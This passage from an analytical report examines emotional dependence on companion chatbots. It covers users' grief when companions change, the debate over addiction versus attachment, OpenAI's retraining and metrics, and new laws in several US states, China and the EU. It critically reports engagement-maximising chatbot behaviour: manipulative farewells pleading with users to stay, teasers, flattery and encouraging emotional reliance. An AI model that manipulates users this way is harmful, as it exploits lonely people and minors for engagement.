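The researchers also quote a message that Character.ai showed in 2025 to users who were about to delete their accounts. It warned them that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". The message was fixed text in the app, so it is good evidence of deliberate design, but it is not evidence that anyone stayed because of it.

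### Grief when a companion changes

Companies sometimes alter or remove a companion chatbot without warning, which lets researchers observe how users react to a loss they did not choose. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but acknowledges that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition.

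The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion* includes a Spanish study of another Replika forum, where users whose companions had been wiped wrote of pain, helplessness and "losing a lifeline". It also covers an interview study of 25 people in Norway, which found that updates and glitches destroyed users' trust and made the companion seem like someone else. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that a newer study also found grief after personality updates.

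These reactions to a real loss are evidence of emotional dependence, but people also grieve for a dog without having been addicted to it. Replika's users could still talk to their companions after the change, so they missed a particular personality or kind of intimacy rather than chatting itself. Some of the Norwegian users gave up the relationship after an update, whereas an addicted person would be expected to struggle to stop. Forum posts also overrepresent people who were upset, since users who weren't bothered by the change had little reason to write.

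### Addiction, attachment or neither

Researchers who speak of addiction mostly use six components proposed by the psychologist Griffiths: salience, mood modification, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Shen and colleagues found all of these except tolerance in the Reddit entries they studied. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that another team found all six in 318 posts by teenagers. Shen and colleagues argue that refusing to recognise such problems leaves people without diagnosis or help.

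The components are easier to meet than they sound. Someone who has just fallen in love, or is finishing a novel, thinks about little else and feels better for it, which would count as salience and mood modification. Researchers also apply the components inconsistently. Shen and colleagues use salience to mean that the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour, but in the account of the teenagers' posts it means a deepening emotional attachment to chatbots in place of people, which comes closer to describing a relationship.

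A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, makes the opposing case. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured, regardless of the terms the studies used. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies demonstrate neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that using a chatbot for reassurance or to improve one's mood is not by itself a disorder, and that problematic use requires losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

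A lack of proof in 12 studies doesn't show that nobody is addicted. The review covers literature only up to 2025 and, by its own account, is not exhaustive, partly because the records of the original search did not survive. Its case for stricter evidence is still sound. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a survey of research on problematic AI use, points out that no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. The nearest established condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization defines by impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to it over other activities, and continuation despite harm, typically over 12 months. A single Reddit post can describe all three signs, but it isn't enough to confirm that they lasted.

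On attachment, the review seems to contradict De Freitas, who argues that relationships with AI companions show all four markers of attachment. But his evidence comes from separate studies of different people and products, and nobody has shown that the same people's bonds with the same chatbot have all four markers and remain stable. De Freitas may be right about what such a bond could be, but as Impram and Szabo point out, researchers have yet to demonstrate one.

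Much of the argument is about the threshold for a disorder, but people can be worse off well below it. Hailey was dependent in the ordinary sense, though nothing in her history proves that she was addicted.

### What would settle it

Addiction, attachment and ordinary heavy use lead to different predictions, which researchers could test in people who already use chatbots heavily.

| Observation | Addiction | Attachment | Ordinary heavy use |
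|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets a daily limit, and logs record whether they keep to it for a year | They break it again and again, despite wanting to keep it | They break it mainly when distressed | They mostly keep it, or change it without much trouble |
| The chatbot disappears, and an equally capable one replaces it | The replacement soon relieves the distress | The user still misses the original | The user switches with little distress |
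| Use begins to damage sleep, work or friendships | They continue although they recognise the harm | They may continue, but to protect the relationship | They cut back |

The year of logs matters most, because impaired control is central to every strict definition of addiction and people don't report their own habits reliably. Such a study would need to recruit people who have struggled to quit, since the two-week abstention trial probably missed them.

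Even repeated failure to quit would not show that the addiction is specific to chatbots. The case for a distinct addiction is stronger if people who give up Character.ai return to it and no other pastime satisfies them. But if those who used it for roleplay spend just as many uncontrolled hours on games, fan fiction or daydreaming instead, the chatbot was one outlet for an older problem. For people who ask questions compulsively, clinicians could treat the underlying anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder without restricting the chatbot. If the questions then stopped, there would be little reason to diagnose a separate addiction.

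## What reduces the risk: product changes and law

Companies and lawmakers can act without first settling whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction. A company can change how it trains a model, what the model writes, or how the rest of the app works. Since late 2025, several governments have begun requiring some of these changes.

### Training against emotional reliance

If rewarding instant approval teaches a model to please people, using later ratings might teach it to give better answers. For example, the man with the changed mole could rate ChatGPT's answer after his dermatologist's appointment, when he knows whether it was sound. But later ratings are slow to arrive and scarce, and like instant ones, they miss any harm that users never discover. Developers would also need to ask users whether the answer helped, because asking whether they want to come back would reward attachment.

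OpenAI instead trained its model directly against bad replies. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides describing good and bad replies to users who seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, and OpenAI released a retrained GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

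| Measurement | Earlier model | Change in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings on hard cases (sample of 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard cases | GPT-5 from August 2025 | From about 49% of replies to 2% |

The automated result probably overstates the new model's improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had described the August model as better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance, so the October model should have beaten GPT-4o by a wider margin than it beat the August model, but the clinicians oddly found a narrower one. The clinicians also agreed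 on only 71–77% of replies across the sensitive topics they rated, which leaves doubt about what an ideal reply is.

The 80% estimate depends on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and that these signs appear in about 0.03% of messages, or three in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every three messages that showed these signs.

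All three measurements score the chatbot's replies. OpenAI did not report whether attached users wrote to ChatGPT less, felt less distress without it or saw more of their friends. It did add emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models, which could reveal before release that an update makes the problem worse.

### Changing the reply

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to write a good reply to a lonely user. The user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The retrained model answers that it is "here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them," then says it can be there anytime and asks what makes talking to it easier. The judge in the EUDAIMONIA benchmark might count the promise of availability as an engagement hook. The question might help the person work out why they avoid people, but it also invites another message, so a metric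 based on message counts would penalise the reply whether or not the question helped.

Some evidence supports pointing users towards other people. Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* reports that, among Reddit users who described themselves as addicted, building real-world relationships helped most if they had become emotionally attached to a chatbot. Others cut down by writing, drawing or playing games. These accounts come from people who succeeded in cutting down, and some may have found friends because they were already chatting less. Advice to call a friend also does little to help users who have no friends.

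How a chatbot should end a conversation about a doubt depends on what could settle the doubt. It can give the man with the mole a calibrated answer, refer him to a dermatologist and stop there, but no examination can tell a woman whether to leave her partner. In 2025 OpenAI began retraining ChatGPT to respond to questions like hers with prompts for reflection instead of a verdict. This leaves the decision to her, but it could easily make the conversation longer, and a person who seeks reassurance compulsively may rephrase the question.

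Giving hints before solutions has better evidence behind it. The fractions study by Maier and colleagues found no clear loss of skill among people whose assistant gave guidance first, though it tested them after only one session. Hints would annoy someone who only needs a letter written. A chatbot could ask once whether the user wants to learn or just get the task done, and remember the answer.

Having chatbots say a friendly goodbye when a user wants to leave is the easiest change to defend. In the experiment with Jessie, people left soonest after this kind of goodbye, and users lose nothing of value by getting one. Nobody has tested whether it also reduces dependence.

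### Reminders, limits and settings

OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement includes no figures on whether users took breaks. Several laws now require reminders of some kind, at long intervals. California requires them every three hours for minors. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires them every three hours for all users. Washington State requires them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026).

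Few conversations last three hours. Conversations in which Cleverbot users mentioned being lonely averaged 34 minutes. Someone could talk to a companion for an hour every night and never see a three-hour reminder, and neither would a student who asks forty short questions a day.

Many of these notices tell users that they are not talking to a human. Karen Shen, who led the Reddit study, thinks this could help because some users don't know. But most people who grow attached to a chatbot probably do know, and their attachment doesn't depend on it being human. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice was no less influential when people believed an AI had written it.

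Time limits are a stronger measure. From July 2027, California will require default limits for minors of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. The closest evidence on such limits comes from the two-week abstention trial. Abstaining slightly reduced loneliness, but the participants were adults who gave up AI assistants entirely. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's app.

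California will also require chatbots to turn off notifications and long-term memory for minors by default. Turning off notifications removes an external trigger to use the chatbot. Turning off memory may achieve less, since memory made little difference to attachment in trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Google DeepMind.

Adults mostly have to rely on settings. A user who dislikes teasers can tell ChatGPT to stop writing them, and one who finds a companion too clingy can ask it to be less affectionate. This suits people who want to use chatbots less and can plan ahead, but those who most want a bond are likely to make the chatbot warmer.

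Making a chatbot colder for everyone risks hurting people who are already attached to it. Vecchione and colleagues describe model updates as ruptures in relationships that some people had come to rely on for support, and Replika's users grieved when the company removed erotic roleplay. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with cold chatbots ended in no worse emotional health than people with warm ones, but the trial didn't test what happens when a warm companion turns cold. Until someone tests that, companies have good reason to announce such changes early and make them gradually.

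### What the laws prohibit

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT, because people use ChatGPT for much more than work. Companies must have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

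SB 243 does not prohibit chatbot features designed to keep people using them. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that duty before the bill passed.

A second California law, SB 1119, comes much closer to the behaviour in question. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a minor:

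- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- giving praise out of proportion to the context

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, so the three-hour reminder seems to lapse six months before the new limits begin.

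New York goes further for minors. Its existing companion law requires notices and little else that affects engagement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a new law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve features for minors, including emotional appeals, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, and any suggestion of a personal relationship. It applies to nearly any chatbot whose conversations are not limited to one narrow purpose.

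Washington's law starts on the same day, as does a similar one in Oregon, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists excessive praise and prompting a minor to return for emotional support as examples.

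China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults too. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must promptly stop interacting. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must send a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

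The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the effect of the draft rules would depend largely on whether they covered only companion apps or nearly all chatbots. The final rules exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools unless they provide ongoing emotional interaction. These uses are hard to separate in practice. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had started with tasks such as emails and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing.

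Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, and a few extra minutes of chat are unlikely to count as significant harm.

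In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. This kind of inquiry gathers information but does not itself prohibit anything.

The table applies the wording of each law to four kinds of reply. Courts may read some of these provisions differently.

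| Law | Whom the relevant rules protect | Manipulative farewell | Teaser | Reassurance loop | Effortless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Mainly minors | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 1119 (July 2027) | Minors | Yes | Doubtful | Partly, through time limits | Only through time limits |
| New York's existing law | Everyone | No | No | No | No |
| New York's new law (January 2027) | Minors | Yes | Doubtful | Partly, if the chatbot raises the worry itself | No |
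| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Minors | Yes, within an emotional relationship | Doubtful | Only if it invites a return for support | No |
| China's measures | Users of emotional services | Yes | Yes, if it delays an exit | Only in emotional services | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Only with significant harm | Very unlikely | Only with significant harm | Very unlikely |

These laws barely address mental effort. A chatbot that writes every paragraph for a student doesn't break any of them, even if she has said she wants to learn.

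### One goodbye under different laws

Suppose a 16-year-old has been talking to a companion app for forty minutes and says he is going to bed. The chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" and begs him to stay.

In California in December 2026, this reply breaks no rule in SB 243, because the reminder isn't due for more than two hours and the boy knows he is talking to a machine. From July 2027, new rules would cover the same reply because it discourages a break and probably implies an emotion. A prosecutor would still have to show the company had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies. The penalty would be up to $5,000 for each affected child if the company was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. The boy could sue for emotional harm only if he had suffered serious distress.

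From January, New York law would prohibit the chatbot's plea as an emotional appeal. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation without proving that the boy was harmed or that the company meant to keep him talking. In China, the reply would count as obstructing his exit. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can begin with a warning. Fines start at about $1,500 and apply if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

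If the user were 30, California and New York would offer almost no protection against the plea, while China's rule would still apply.

The American laws apply less clearly to a message such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing" than to a plea to stay. The message contains no emotional appeal, flattery or claim of feeling. New York bans outputs that optimise engagement only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails, which this one does not. California could argue that it discourages a break, though less easily than with a plea. Yet this was the most effective of the farewells that De Freitas's team tested, and it hardly put people off. The laws are clearest about the tactics that users already resent, which companies have some commercial reason to drop anyway.

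### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits also cover adults, because they rely on general consumer protection or product liability law. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT worked "exactly as designed: to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Friend or Tool?*). SB 1119, "Adam's Law," is named after him. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

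These allegations combine intent, dependence and other harms, each of which needs separate proof. A product liability claim can succeed without proof that a company intended to make users dependent, if a defective design caused the harm.

In May 2025, in an early court ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.ai to go ahead. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide had brought the suit. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

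### Intent, speech and adult choice

Intent is hard to prove when a model writes each reply anew, so legislators increasingly define violations by what the chatbot does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a draft of the bill that defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement." Proving even the effect would have required evidence about engagement. The final law prohibits disproportionate praise, and intent mainly affects the size of the penalty.

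This makes enforcement easier, but it also prohibits some caring replies. New York's ban on unprompted questions about feelings could stop a chatbot from asking a teenager who mentions a bad day how she is coping. The same law forbids using personal or health information from an earlier session. Without that information, a chatbot cannot detect that a boy is asking about the same illness for the fifth night in a row and that it should stop reassuring him. California's law handles this better by making an exception for information necessary for a child's safety.

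The free speech objection is also stronger against lists of forbidden statements than against time limits or rules about notifications. New York prohibits chatbots from giving minors anything framed as a personal opinion, which would cover a view about a novel as well as a plea to keep chatting. The Florida ruling did not settle the free speech question. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had a related worry about a separate California law on social media. It thought the law's broad definition of "addictive features" would cut young people off from essential information.

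Trade groups object to the cost and detail of SB 1119, although OpenAI supported the final bill. The law partly addresses these objections by exempting companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032. Larger companies' first audits are due by 2029, and auditors must describe any testing of whether the safeguards work. These audits could finally produce evidence on whether time limits work, but the full reports will be confidential.

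An adult who enjoys a devoted AI companion and neglects nobody has a fair claim to be left alone, and this is the hardest objection to regulation. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that chatbot bills in effect "seek to regulate loneliness." *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the earlier New York and California laws. It finds that the American approach lets users decide how intimate to be with an AI and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within such relationships.

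Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises China's rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and proposes considering mental state as well. This would fit the evidence better, since a lonely 40-year-old may be more susceptible than a contented 17-year-old. But to judge users' mental state, a company would have to monitor what they confide, which would seriously reduce their privacy.

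Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed kept using chatbots because they lacked other support, which complicates the appeal to choice. One wanted somebody to talk things through with but had only a chatbot, and restricting it would not give her that person. The researchers therefore want regulators to examine the incentives behind chatbot design, not only individual replies. A rule against manipulative replies to users who say goodbye fits that approach, even for adults, because people could still talk to a companion chatbot for as long as they like. The rule would apply only once they had said they wanted to stop.
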